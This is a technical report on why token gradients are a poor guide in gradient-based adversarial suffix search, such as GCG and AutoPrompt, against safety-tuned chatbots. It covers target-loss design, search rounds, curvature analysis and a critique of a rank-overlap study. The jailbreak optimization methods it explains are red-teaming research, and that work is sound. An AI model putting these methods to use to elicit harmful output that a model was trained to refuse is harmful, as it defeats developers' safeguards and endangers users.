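# Why gradients through one-hot token relaxations poorly guide discrete prompt search

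## Tokens, one-hot vectors and the search for adversarial prompts

Discrete prompt search is the automatic search for text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Safety researchers use it mostly to test chatbots. They pick an answer that the chatbot should refuse to give, and a program looks for a string of characters that elicits it when added to the user's question. Most of these programs use the gradient, a tool from neural network training that gives the direction in which a small change to the input lowers an error score fastest. But a program can only replace one word with another, not change a word by a small amount, so it has to use the gradient to guess the effect of a large change, and the guess is often wrong. It is hard to say how much of the difficulty of prompt search comes from this error, because there are several other possible explanations.

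Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are fixed pieces such as words, parts of words and symbols. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which contains about 32,000 tokens for models like Meta's Llama, according to Zou, Wang and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It writes a reply by adding one token at a time and recomputing the probabilities after each addition.

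### The target of the search

A model trained only on internet text will continue any text, including harmful text, so developers train it further. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) describes the two usual techniques: instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes it towards answers that human raters prefer. The result is an "aligned" model. This report uses the word in the same narrow sense as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023), to mean a model that its developers have tuned not to generate harmful content.

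An adversarial suffix is a string of optimized tokens that an attacker appends to a request. The search changes only these tokens. The request stays fixed, and so does the surrounding text that the user cannot edit, such as the developer's instructions and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The suffix need not mean anything, and it usually looks like nonsense.

An automated search needs a numerical score for how close a prompt is to succeeding. Compliance is hard to score directly because many different answers would count, and the program would have to generate each reply before judging it. Attackers instead score the probability that the reply opens with a short phrase agreeing to the request. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful output tends to continue without further help. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful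 answer, but this would require one specific wording when many would do, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. They also considered targeting only the first agreeable word, but a suffix could achieve that by changing the subject to something harmless. They chose an opening phrase that both agrees to the request and restates it.

Write $x_{1:n}$ for the $n$ tokens of the input, suffix included, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the target phrase. The target loss is the negative log-probability of the phrase:

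$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(y_{1:H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x_{1:n}, y_{1:i-1})$$

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to open with the phrase, and about 6.9 if the phrase has one chance in a thousand. The target tokens are fixed in advance, so a single run of the model (a forward pass) gives every term of the sum.

A low target loss is still only a proxy for a harmful reply, and the two can differ widely. Zhang, Jing and Wan (2024), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance*, scored the same attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, in two ways. Single runs of GCG, the search method explained below, succeeded on 56% of requests when replies were checked for particular phrases, but on only 34% when another language model judged whether the replies were harmful. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how success was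 judged.

### Why a gradient exists at all

A token is a discrete entry in a vocabulary, so we cannot differentiate with respect to it. The workaround starts with how a model represents tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, stored as a row of an embedding matrix $W$. The model reads in a token by looking up its row.

The lookup can equally well be a multiplication. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write the token at position $t$ as a one-hot vector $e_{x_t}$, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by $W$ keeps one row and wipes out the others:

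$$v_t = e_{x_t} W = W[x_t]$$

A toy vocabulary of four tokens might have an embedding matrix with rows $(2,0)$, $(1,3)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,2)$. The one-hot vector of the second token is $(0,1,0,0)$, and multiplying it by the matrix gives the second row, $(1,3)$, which is the embedding a lookup would return.

The multiplication also accepts vectors that are not one-hot. For example, $(0, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$, an equal mix of the second and third tokens, gives $(0.5, 2)$. No token has that embedding, but the rest of the model can still process it. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) use this extension in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. They feed the model a mixture of embeddings weighted by a probability vector, and note that a one-hot vector gives back the ordinary embedding. The one-hot relaxation treats the entries of the one-hot vector as continuous variables,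 which makes the target loss a smooth function of those entries, so it has a gradient.

The gradient is also cheap. A backward pass, the same computation that developers run during training, yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position; call it $g_t$. By the chain rule, the entry of the one-hot gradient for position $t$ and vocabulary token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (e_{x_t})_i} = \langle g_t, W[i] \rangle$$

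that is, the inner product of $g_t$ with the embedding of token $i$. In the toy vocabulary, if $g_t = (1,-1)$, the four entries are $2$, $-2$, $-1$ and $-3$, so the fourth token looks like the best replacement. This list, one number per vocabulary token, is the token gradient. A single backward pass provides it for every position of the suffix at once, provided the attacker has the model's weights.

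Entry $i$ of the token gradient describes how the loss would change if a tiny amount of token $i$ were mixed in at that position. A search replaces the whole token, so the gradient only approximates the resulting change in loss.

### One round of GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the method that Zou and colleagues introduced in July 2023, and most later work starts from it. It begins with a suffix of placeholder tokens and repeats the following round:

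1. Run the model forward on the current suffix and then backward once, to get the token gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries, meaning those with the largest predicted fall in loss.
3. Build $B$ trial suffixes, each differing from the current one by a single token. For each trial, draw a position at random, then a token at random from the shortlist for that position.
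4. Run the model forward on every trial suffix and compute its true target loss.
5. Make the trial suffix with the lowest loss the new current suffix.

The original paper's comparisons used a 20-token suffix, $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 rounds of search, which Li and colleagues count as 256,000 trial suffixes per attack. In their informal account, Zou and colleagues mention about 200 trials per round, and Zhang and colleagues used a batch of 32 with 10 suffix tokens, so success rates from different papers rarely reflect equal search effort.

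GCG uses the gradient only as a coarse filter. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, each round has about 640,000 possible single swaps, and testing them all would take as many forward passes. The shortlists keep 20 × 256 = 5,120 of them, or 0.8%, and the random batch then tests at most a tenth of those. GCG ignores the order within a shortlist, so the token with the largest predicted fall in loss is as likely to be tested as the one ranked 256th.

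GCG uses the gradient only to propose swaps, then chooses among them by computing the true loss with a forward pass on the actual tokens. A bad gradient estimate therefore cannot make a swap that raises the loss look like one that lowers it, as it could in a method that followed the gradient without checking the loss. But it can fill the shortlist with poor candidates and leave out good ones, which wastes forward passes. The published algorithm also takes the best of the 512 trials without comparing it with the current suffix, so the loss goes up in any round where every trial is worse.

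### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the gradient trick to fool programs that read news articles character by character and sort them by topic. It represented a swap of character $a$ for character $b$ as a vector with $-1$ at $a$ and $+1$ at $b$, and estimated the swap's effect as the gradient entry for $b$ minus the entry for $a$, so one backward pass replaced a forward pass for every possible swap. HotFlip chose swaps directly by this estimate and combined them with a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label, and clearly outperformed random character changes.

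Later methods used the estimate only to shortlist swaps, which they then checked exactly. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, adapted a search of this kind from Wallace and colleagues (2019) to find prompts that reveal what a language model has learned about facts and sentiment, rather than to attack it. AutoPrompt shortlists the top $k$ tokens for one position by the estimate, runs the model on each of them and keeps the best. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, say that AutoPrompt and GCG rely on large batches to make up for inaccurate gradient predictions. They also distinguish the two methods on the grounds that AutoPrompt takes gradients with respect to embeddings and GCG with respect to one-hot vectors. This difference is only notational, because by the chain rule above both methods compute the same inner products and rank the tokens identically.

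Guo and colleagues' Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) instead stays in the relaxed space for the whole optimization. It keeps a table of adjustable scores, one for each position and token, and converts them into probabilities. It then draws noisy mixtures of tokens from a distribution called the Gumbel-softmax, whose temperature setting controls how close the mixtures come to one-hot vectors. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the scores, and the method samples and tests real tokens only at the end. GBDA was very effective against text classifiers, reducing the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model, on a news-sorting task from 95.1% to 2.5%.

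In March 2023, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan et al., 2023) returned to single swaps with ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), which can search for a prompt and an output together. ARCA computes part of the score exactly and approximates the rest by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, instead of relying on the gradient at the current token. Jones et al. averaged the gradients to reduce the variance of the estimate and to fit the loss better far from the current token, since "first-order approximations degrade with distance". As in AutoPrompt, ARCA then evaluates the top $k$ tokens exactly and picks the best one.

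GCG followed four months later with a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt. In each round, AutoPrompt tries replacements at a single position, whereas GCG spreads the same number of trials over all positions. Zou and colleagues tested both on 100 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. GCG succeeded on 88% with Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, against 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. GBDA and PEZ, another gradient-based optimizer, produced none of the strings on either model. AutoPrompt and GCG had the same gradient formula, shortlist size and number of forward passes per round, so the gain came from spreading the trials over all positions. A gradient-guided method's low success rate therefore does not by itself show how bad the gradient is.

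### Why images are easier

By the time GCG appeared in 2023, researchers had been attacking image models for about a decade with much simpler methods. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change a pixel by a very small amount, and the gradient predicts the effect of a small enough change well. The attacker computes a new gradient after each step, so no single prediction has to hold over a long distance. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the trouble that gradient-based methods have with language models to their discrete input.

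Carlini and colleagues tested both continuous and discrete attacks. For the continuous attack, they took three open systems that accept images along with text and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent for at most 500 steps. This produced the toxic output they wanted in every case. One of the systems, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to Vicuna as vectors in the same space as token embeddings. When they attacked Vicuna through text, with up to thirty free tokens, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous input, because they set no tight limit on how far the image could change, and an image has many more numbers to adjust than thirty tokens do. But the image results do show that a continuous attack could elicit harmful output from systems of this kind.

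### Four explanations

The literature offers four accounts of why the search is so much harder in text, and more than one of them can be true.

The first explanation is that the gradient is a poor estimate of a swap's effect. The token gradient describes tiny changes, but a swap is a large one, so the shortlist is poor. Li and colleagues count this among the main causes of GCG's inefficiency. If this is right, ranking the swaps better would remove much of the difficulty.

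A second explanation is the size of the search space. Twenty positions with 32,000 choices each allow about $10^{90}$ suffixes, and Jones and colleagues add that the prompts which produce a given behaviour are sparse among them. Even a perfect ranking of single swaps would cover only the suffixes that differ from the current one by one token.

The shape of the loss also makes the search difficult. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) calls the space of suffixes "non-smooth, nonconvex". In such a space, prompts that differ by one token can have very different losses, and a greedy search, which accepts only swaps that lower the loss, can reach a suffix that no single swap improves. It would then be stuck even with the exact loss of every possible swap.

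The last possible explanation is that the model's alignment training works, and few or no token sequences trigger the unwanted output. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that the attacks are too weak. If alignment training does work, the search fails because there is little to find, and a better gradient would not help.

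## What a gradient can say about swapping one token for another

Any difficulty the gradient causes in prompt search comes from one linear approximation. The program computes the slope of the target loss at the current token and uses it to estimate the loss for every other token in the vocabulary. Because the loss is not linear, these estimates can be inaccurate for tokens far from the current one.

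### The linear estimate

Keep the whole input the same except for the token at position $t$, and treat the target loss as a function of that position's embedding $v_t$. Swapping in vocabulary token $i$ moves the embedding by $\Delta_i = W[i] - v_t$. A first-order Taylor expansion then predicts the change in loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(v_t + \Delta_i) - \mathcal{L}(v_t) \approx \langle g_t, \Delta_i \rangle = \langle g_t, W[i] \rangle - \langle g_t, v_t \rangle$$

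This is the linear estimate. It equals the token-gradient entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one, which is the difference HotFlip used. In the toy vocabulary above, with $g_t = (1,-1)$, the estimate for replacing the second token with the fourth is $-3 - (-2) = -1$.

The subtracted entry is the same for every candidate at a given position, so GCG can leave it out without changing the ranking there. But without the subtraction, the sign of an entry doesn't indicate whether a swap should help. The third toy token has an entry of $-1$, yet the estimated change in loss from swapping it in is $+1$. The subtracted entry also differs between positions, so raw entries from different positions are not comparable. GCG avoids comparing them by making a separate shortlist for each position, but this gives every position 256 candidates, even where none looks promising.

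### The term that the estimate drops

The next term of the Taylor expansion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta_i^\top H_t\, \Delta_i$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian, a $d \times d$ table of second derivatives. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how the gradient itself changes as the embedding moves. To see when this term matters, split the swap into a distance $r$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, so that $\Delta_i = r u$. Up to second order, the change in loss is

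$$r\,\langle g_t, u \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2} r^2\, u^\top H_t\, u$$

Doubling the distance doubles the linear part and quadruples the curved part. Suppose the direction points downhill, so that $\langle g_t, u \rangle$ is negative, and the loss curves upwards along it. The two parts then cancel at the distance

$$r^* = \frac{2\,|\langle g_t, u \rangle|}{u^\top H_t\, u}$$

Swapping in a token further away than this distance raises the loss, although the linear estimate predicts a fall that grows with distance. The loss is lowest at half this distance. Where the loss curves downwards instead, a swap lowers it by more than the estimate predicts, so a good token may be left off the shortlist.

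The value of $r^*$ also shrinks as the slope gets smaller. If the loss is almost flat in the direction of a swap, curvature can dominate even when the two tokens are close together.

Li and colleagues write the error of the linear estimate as $o(\lVert W[i] - v_t \rVert)$, meaning it shrinks faster than the distance as the distance goes to zero. This is true of any differentiable function, but token swaps cannot approach that limit. The vocabulary is finite, so even the nearest other token is some fixed distance away, and the notation gives no bound on the error there.

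Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, use a bound that does contain a number. They assume that the curvature never exceeds some constant $\beta$, from which it follows that

$$\mathcal{L}(v_t + \Delta_i) \le \mathcal{L}(v_t) + \langle g_t, \Delta_i \rangle + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

A swap is guaranteed to lower the loss only if its predicted decrease exceeds $\beta/2$ times the squared distance. Since $\beta$ must be at least as large as the greatest curvature along any swap's path, the guarantee probably covers few real swaps. Other swaps may still lower the loss, but the gradient at the current token is not enough to show that they will.

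### A jump between corners

In the relaxed space, each one-hot vector is a corner, and a swap from token $a$ to token $b$ is a jump along the edge that joins two corners. A point on the edge is a mixture, with weight $1-s$ on $a$ and weight $s$ on $b$. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the target loss at that mixture. The linear estimate is $\varphi'(0)$, the slope at the very start of the edge, whereas the true loss change depends on the slope all the way along:

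$$\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(s)\, ds$$

The gradient's estimate matches the true change in loss if the slope stays constant along the line between the two tokens' one-hot vectors. Averaging the slope at many points on that line would give the true change, but each point needs its own run of the model, and a single forward pass on the new token gives the same answer. The gradient is worth computing only because one backward pass gives estimates for the whole vocabulary.

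There is little reason to expect a constant slope along an edge. The network is trained only on real tokens, which lie at the corners, and never on a mixture such as the toy embedding $(0.5, 2)$. Training therefore shapes the loss at the corners, and the loss along the edges follows from the architecture.

Even the losses of all possible texts do not determine the token gradient. To see this, let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the entries for tokens $a$ and $b$ in the relaxed vector at one position, and add the term $c\,p_a p_b$ to the loss. At every corner at least one of the two entries is zero, so the loss of every real text stays the same. However, the linear estimate for swapping $a$ for $b$ changes by $c$, which can be any number. Real gradients are less arbitrary than this, because a network is built from fairly smooth functions and all tokens share one embedding space, but how informative they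 are has to be measured.

### Optimal for the wrong function

Wang and colleagues state as a proposition that GCG's token selection is the optimal one-hot solution to the linear approximation of the loss at the current prompt.

The proof is short. Let $E_0$ be the one-hot encoding of the current prompt and $E'$ the encoding after a swap of $a$ for $b$ at position $j$. The difference $E' - E_0$ is zero everywhere except at position $j$, where it has $-1$ at $a$ and $+1$ at $b$. If $h$ is the token gradient at that position, the linearized loss of the new prompt is

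$$\mathcal{L}(E_0) + h_b - h_a$$

Token $a$ is already in place, so $h_a$ is a constant, and the best $b$ is the token with the lowest entry $h_b$. (Wang and colleagues write this choice as the largest entry, although they set the problem up as a minimization. To lower the loss, a search needs the most negative entry, which is what GCG uses.)

The result applies only to the linearized loss, so the quality of GCG's ranking depends on how accurate the linearization is. No other way of sorting the same gradient entries can do better on the linearized loss, so a better shortlist has to use more information, such as the distances between tokens or the true loss of a few candidates.

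Wang and colleagues point out that the standard gradient attacks on image models, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, are also optimal in the proposition's sense. The difference is that image attacks take steps small enough for the linear approximation to hold, while a token swap is often too large a step.

### A worked example

Take a model with two-dimensional embeddings. The current token sits at $(0,0)$, and moving to $(x, y)$ changes the loss by

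$$-x + x^2 + y^2$$

The gradient at the origin is $(-1, 0)$, so the loss falls fastest in the direction of increasing $x$. The vocabulary offers three replacements.

| Token | Embedding | Distance | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2.00 | −2.00 | +2.00 |
| C | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.41 | −0.40 | −0.23 |

Ranking by the gradient puts B first, then A, then C, but B is the worst of the three, since it is the only one that raises the loss. Along the $x$ axis the slope is $-1$ and the second derivative is 2, so the formula above gives $r^* = 1$. B lies at twice that distance, and A is at the minimum.

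GCG's forward passes would catch this mistake if A or C were also among the trials. With a shortlist of one token, the search would move to B, because GCG takes the best trial without comparing it with the current suffix. At B the gradient is $(3, 0)$, and the largest predicted fall, $-6$, is for the original token at the origin. The search would then alternate between the origin and B forever and never try A. GCG's long shortlist and large batch protect it from this.

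The example also helps to explain a diagnosis that appears in two proposals for improving GCG. If $\theta$ is the angle between a swap and the downhill direction $-g_t$, then

$$\langle g_t, \Delta_i \rangle = -\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \cos\theta$$

A token can score well because it lies in the right direction or because it lies far away, so ranking by the dot product "conflates alignment and step size", as Xu and colleagues put it. Li and colleagues emphasize distance, because when a candidate is far away, the higher-order terms can distort the ranking and push better tokens out of the shortlist.

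B shows the problem with distance. It lies in the same direction as A, so a ranking by angle alone would tie them. A fourth token, D, at $(0.6, 0.8)$, shows the problem with direction. Its predicted change is $-0.6$, which places it ahead of A, but its true change is $+0.4$. D lies 0.6 downhill and 0.8 sideways, and the sideways part contributes nothing to the linear estimate but adds 0.64 to the loss through curvature.

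In a real model, even a shortlisted swap probably moves the embedding mostly at right angles to the gradient, in directions about which the gradient carries no information. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. If token embeddings lay in random directions from the current one, the best aligned of 32,000 tokens in a 4,096-dimensional space, the sizes used in Llama-2-7B, would have a $\cos\theta$ of only about 0.065. Real embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

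If the loss were linear, the longer of two steps in the same downhill direction would be better, and correcting for distance would make the ranking worse. Mixing direction with distance does harm only because the loss curves. The shortlist makes this worse by keeping only the most extreme 0.8% of the entries. At equal angles, the extreme entries belong to the tokens furthest away, for which the estimate is least reliable. Li and colleagues add a penalty for distance, and Xu and colleagues first filter candidates by angle, each following their own diagnosis.

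### Where the curvature comes from

These language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Much of this computation is linear. In *Attribution Patching*, a study of linear estimates inside language models, Nanda counts five sources of non-linearity, and a token swap passes through all of them.

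Attention accounts for two of these. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from one position with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones to get a score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors from those positions, each multiplied by its weight.

If only one score changes, the softmax weight at that position is a sigmoid of the score, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a position has an attention weight of 0.001 and a swap there raises its score by 7. The true weight rises to about 0.52, so the swap redirects about half of the head's attention. But the slope at 0.001 is so small that a linear estimate gives only 0.008. The linear estimate can also be too high. From a weight of 0.5, the same increase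 in score gives an estimate of 2.25, although a weight cannot exceed 1 and the true value is 0.999.

Attention also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the swapped token. The swap changes the weight $\alpha$ on its position and the value vector $v$ that the head reads from there. The product changes by

$$\alpha\,\delta v + v\,\delta \alpha + \delta\alpha\,\delta v$$

and a linear estimate drops the last term. That term matters most when the old token received little attention and the new one receives a lot, because then almost all of the new token's contribution comes from the product of the two changes.

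Normalization is less obvious. Before each main step, a transformer rescales the vector at every position to a standard length, so that the step depends on the vector's direction. Nanda works out that, in the gradient, a change along the vector's own direction has no effect, and a change at right angles to it passes through as if the rescaling factor were constant. This is accurate for a small change but can be far off for a token swap, which replaces the whole embedding. For example, swapping the embedding $(1, 0)$, which already has length 1, for $(0, 10)$ should give the rescaled vector $(0, 1)$, but the linear estimate gives $(1, 10)$. The inner product in the token gradient increases in magnitude with embedding length, even though the network first cancels that length. The cancellation is incomplete because the original vector also continues along the residual stream, where its length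 matters relative to what later layers add.

The remaining two sources are the artificial neurons between attention steps and the softmax at the model's output. Many neurons have an activation function that is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so the gradient doesn't capture the effect of a swap that would switch such a neuron on. The final softmax causes less error early in a search, because the target's log-probability rises almost linearly with its score while the target is unlikely, and levels off only as its probability approaches 1.

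All of these effects accumulate with depth. A change in the first layer alters the queries, keys and neuron inputs of every later layer, so a later layer can be in a flat region before the swap and a steep one after it. Nanda therefore expects linear estimates to work best near the end of a network and worst near the start of a computation that runs through many layers, which is where a token swap enters.

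### Linear estimates tested inside language models

Interpretability researchers, who study which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, have compared gradient estimates with real replacements on a large scale. In their basic experiment, activation patching, they run a model on two similar prompts, replace one internal activation in one run with its value from the other, and measure how the output changes. Each replacement needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would involve 2.7 billion neuron activations.

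Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. If an activation has the value $n$ in one run and $n'$ in the other, the predicted effect of the replacement is

$$(n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching linearly estimates the effect of replacing one activation with another. Applied to token embeddings, it gives the linear estimate for a token swap. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for every activation in the model. Researchers use these estimates much as GCG uses its gradient, to pick out promising candidates that they then check by making the replacement.

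Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 Small with pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and the second had Mary giving the bag instead. The estimates were good for small parts of the model: the outputs of attention heads, their queries, keys and values, and the attention weights. They were bad for the residual stream as a whole and for the first layer of neurons.

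Both failures bear on prompt search. The residual stream entering the first layer is the token's embedding plus information about its position, so replacing it where the two sentences differ is the same as swapping the token. Nanda thinks the first layer of neurons in GPT-2 Small acts largely as an extension of the embedding, and that a linear approximation is unlikely to work on vectors that take only about 50,000 possible values. He predicts that patching at the embedding itself "will likely work terribly", though he describes the list containing this prediction as speculation with limited empirical support.

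Kramár and colleagues made a more systematic comparison on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked neurons and parts of attention heads by estimated effect and then by the effect of a real replacement, and looked for components that mattered but had low estimates. In one test, the model had to name the country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other.

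Kramár and colleagues found two causes of such misses. One was the flat part of the softmax. Many of the missed components were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed an attention weight. When the researchers recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network, most of these misses disappeared. The extra compute was less than two forward passes. This is fairly direct evidence that softmax curvature caused the errors.

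The other cause was cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is $+1.00$ and the indirect effect is $-0.90$, so the true total is $+0.10$. Overstating the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of $+0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Overstating it by 20% gives $-0.08$, which has the wrong sign. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. A token in a suffix also affects the output by many routes, so cancellation could occur in prompt search too, although these experiments did not test token swaps.

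Linear estimates were useful in this work. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching located the important components with less compute than every other method they tested, and did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same approximation to rate the connections between components and reported better results than all existing methods for finding the subnetwork behind a task.

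These successes carry over only partly to prompt search. Interpretability researchers mostly replace one small component at a time, and Kramár and colleagues note that smaller components behave more linearly. They also score a component by the absolute size of its effect, so an estimate with the right size and the wrong sign counts as a success. In prompt search, the same error would put a harmful swap on the shortlist. They report how well the estimates ranked the components, but not how close the estimates came to the true effects.

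Errors have similar effects in both fields. An estimate that is too high wastes a forward pass, as in GCG, while one that is too low means the component or token is never checked.

### Swapping several tokens at once

Everything so far concerns a single swap. If a search changes the tokens at positions $s$ and $t$ together, the expansion up to second order is

$$\langle g_s, \Delta_s \rangle + \langle g_t, \Delta_t \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_s^\top H_{ss} \Delta_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_t^\top H_{tt} \Delta_t + \Delta_s^\top H_{st} \Delta_t$$

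where $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_t$ are the two changes in embedding. The last part is a cross term, which describes how the effect of one swap depends on the other. The gradients at the two positions contain no information about it. Measuring the true loss change of each swap separately does not reveal it either, since it appears only when both swaps are in place.

Cross terms are large when meaning depends on a combination of tokens. Nanda gives the example of a model recalling facts about Bill Gates. Patching in only " Bill" or only " Gates" should do badly, because the model needs both to identify the person. In the simplest version, the loss falls by $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are each 1 if their token is present and 0 if it is not. When neither token is present, the slopes in $x$ and $y$ are both zero and either swap alone leaves the loss unchanged, but making both swaps lowers it by 1.

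GCG changes one token per round and then recomputes the gradient, so it can account for an interaction between two tokens once one of them is in place. But a token that brings no benefit by itself is unlikely to be chosen. Trying every pair of swaps would take too much compute. Twenty positions form 190 pairs, and with 32,000 tokens at each position there are about 195 billion double swaps, compared with 640,000 single ones. Some later methods update several positions at once, including I-GCG, a 2025 variant of GCG that Xu and colleagues use as a baseline. For these methods, adding up the linear estimates of the individual swaps leaves out every interaction between them, so the combined suffix needs its own forward pass.

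## Gradient rankings measured against the true loss

The direct way to check a gradient ranking is to make each swap, run the model and sort the tokens by the resulting loss. Many researchers called the gradient inaccurate without doing this. For example, *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) describes it as "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap, and attributes this to the gap between continuous gradients and discrete tokens. Two studies have since compared the ranking with real swaps. One tried every token in the vocabulary at a few positions, and the other tried samples of tokens during many searches.

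### Every token in the vocabulary

Wang and colleagues took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and picked four suffix positions at random for each. At every position, they substituted each token in the vocabulary and computed the target loss to get the true ranking. They then ranked the same tokens in two other ways, by token gradient, as GCG does, and at random.

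Measuring the true loss for every token at 80 positions required 2.56 million forward passes per model for Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, which have 32,000 tokens each in this experiment. Llama-3, with 128,256 tokens, required 10.3 million.

Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, a score that runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

| Ranking compared with the true one | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B | Mistral-v0.3 7B | Vicuna-v1.5 7B |
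|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token gradient | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.507 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.50 |

They conclude that the gradient is only slightly better than choosing tokens at random. They contrast this with an earlier study of image models, which two of them co-wrote, where the score typically exceeded 0.90. They don't say what that study ranked, how long its lists were or how it weighted them, so the results are only loosely comparable.

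In the same paper, GCG broke both Llama models more often than an otherwise similar search with random swaps did. A worthless shortlist would not explain that advantage, yet these scores, taken at face value, imply that GCG's shortlist is almost worthless. They may therefore be a poor measure of the shortlist's quality.

### How the score weights the list

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap for lists such as search results, where the first few entries matter most. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set out the calculation. Take the first $d$ entries of both lists, count the entries they share and divide by $d$. This gives the agreement $A_d$ at depth $d$. The score is a weighted sum over all depths:

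$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

The parameter $p$, called the persistence, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how fast the weights fall with depth. At $p = 0.99$, each depth has 1% less weight than the one before, and the first 256 depths account for 92% of the total. As $p$ approaches 1, the weights become equal, and for a list of fixed length the score becomes a plain average of the agreements.

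Wang and colleagues do not give their value of $p$ in the paper or its appendices. They describe the score as placing more emphasis on highly ranked tokens, but their random baseline of 0.5 suggests that it hardly did. If two lists of $N$ tokens are in unrelated orders, their first $d$ entries share $d^2/N$ tokens on average, so the expected agreement is $d/N$. With 32,000 tokens and $p = 0.99$, a random order would score about 0.003, whereas a plain average of the agreement over all depths would give 0.5.

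Wang and colleagues almost certainly gave all depths equal or nearly equal weight. Setting $p$ to about 0.99995 would also give a random order a score of 0.5 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but only 0.16 with Llama-3's larger vocabulary, and the reported baseline for Llama-3 is also 0.50.

A software default could explain this, though Wang and colleagues do not name the program they used. In an example on PyPI's *Rank-biased Overlap (RBO)* page, the Python package compares the lists (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). Their agreements at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 1, and the package returns the unweighted average, 0.833. PyTerrier, a library for search-engine research, has a *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)* function that uses $p = 0.99$ by default. The same random ranking of 32,000 tokens would score about 0.5 with the first default and 0.003 with the second.

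### What a score of 0.506 leaves open

If every position in a 32,000-token ranking has equal weight, the top 256 positions, which make up GCG's shortlist, account for only 0.8% of the score. Most of the score depends on how the gradient orders tokens that GCG would never test, such as whether the token ranked 15,000th should have been ranked 25,000th.

The formula shows that the score indicates little about the shortlist. The table below gives the expected results for four hypothetical rankings of 32,000 tokens. The last column counts the swaps that use one of the 256 tokens truly best for their position, assuming GCG tests 512 swaps per round.

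| Hypothetical ranking | Score with equal weights | Score with p = 0.99 | Trials among the true best 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.003 | 4 |
| Slight tilt over the whole list | 0.506 | 0.003 | 4 |
| 50 of the top 256 correct, the rest random | 0.506 | 0.07 | 100 |
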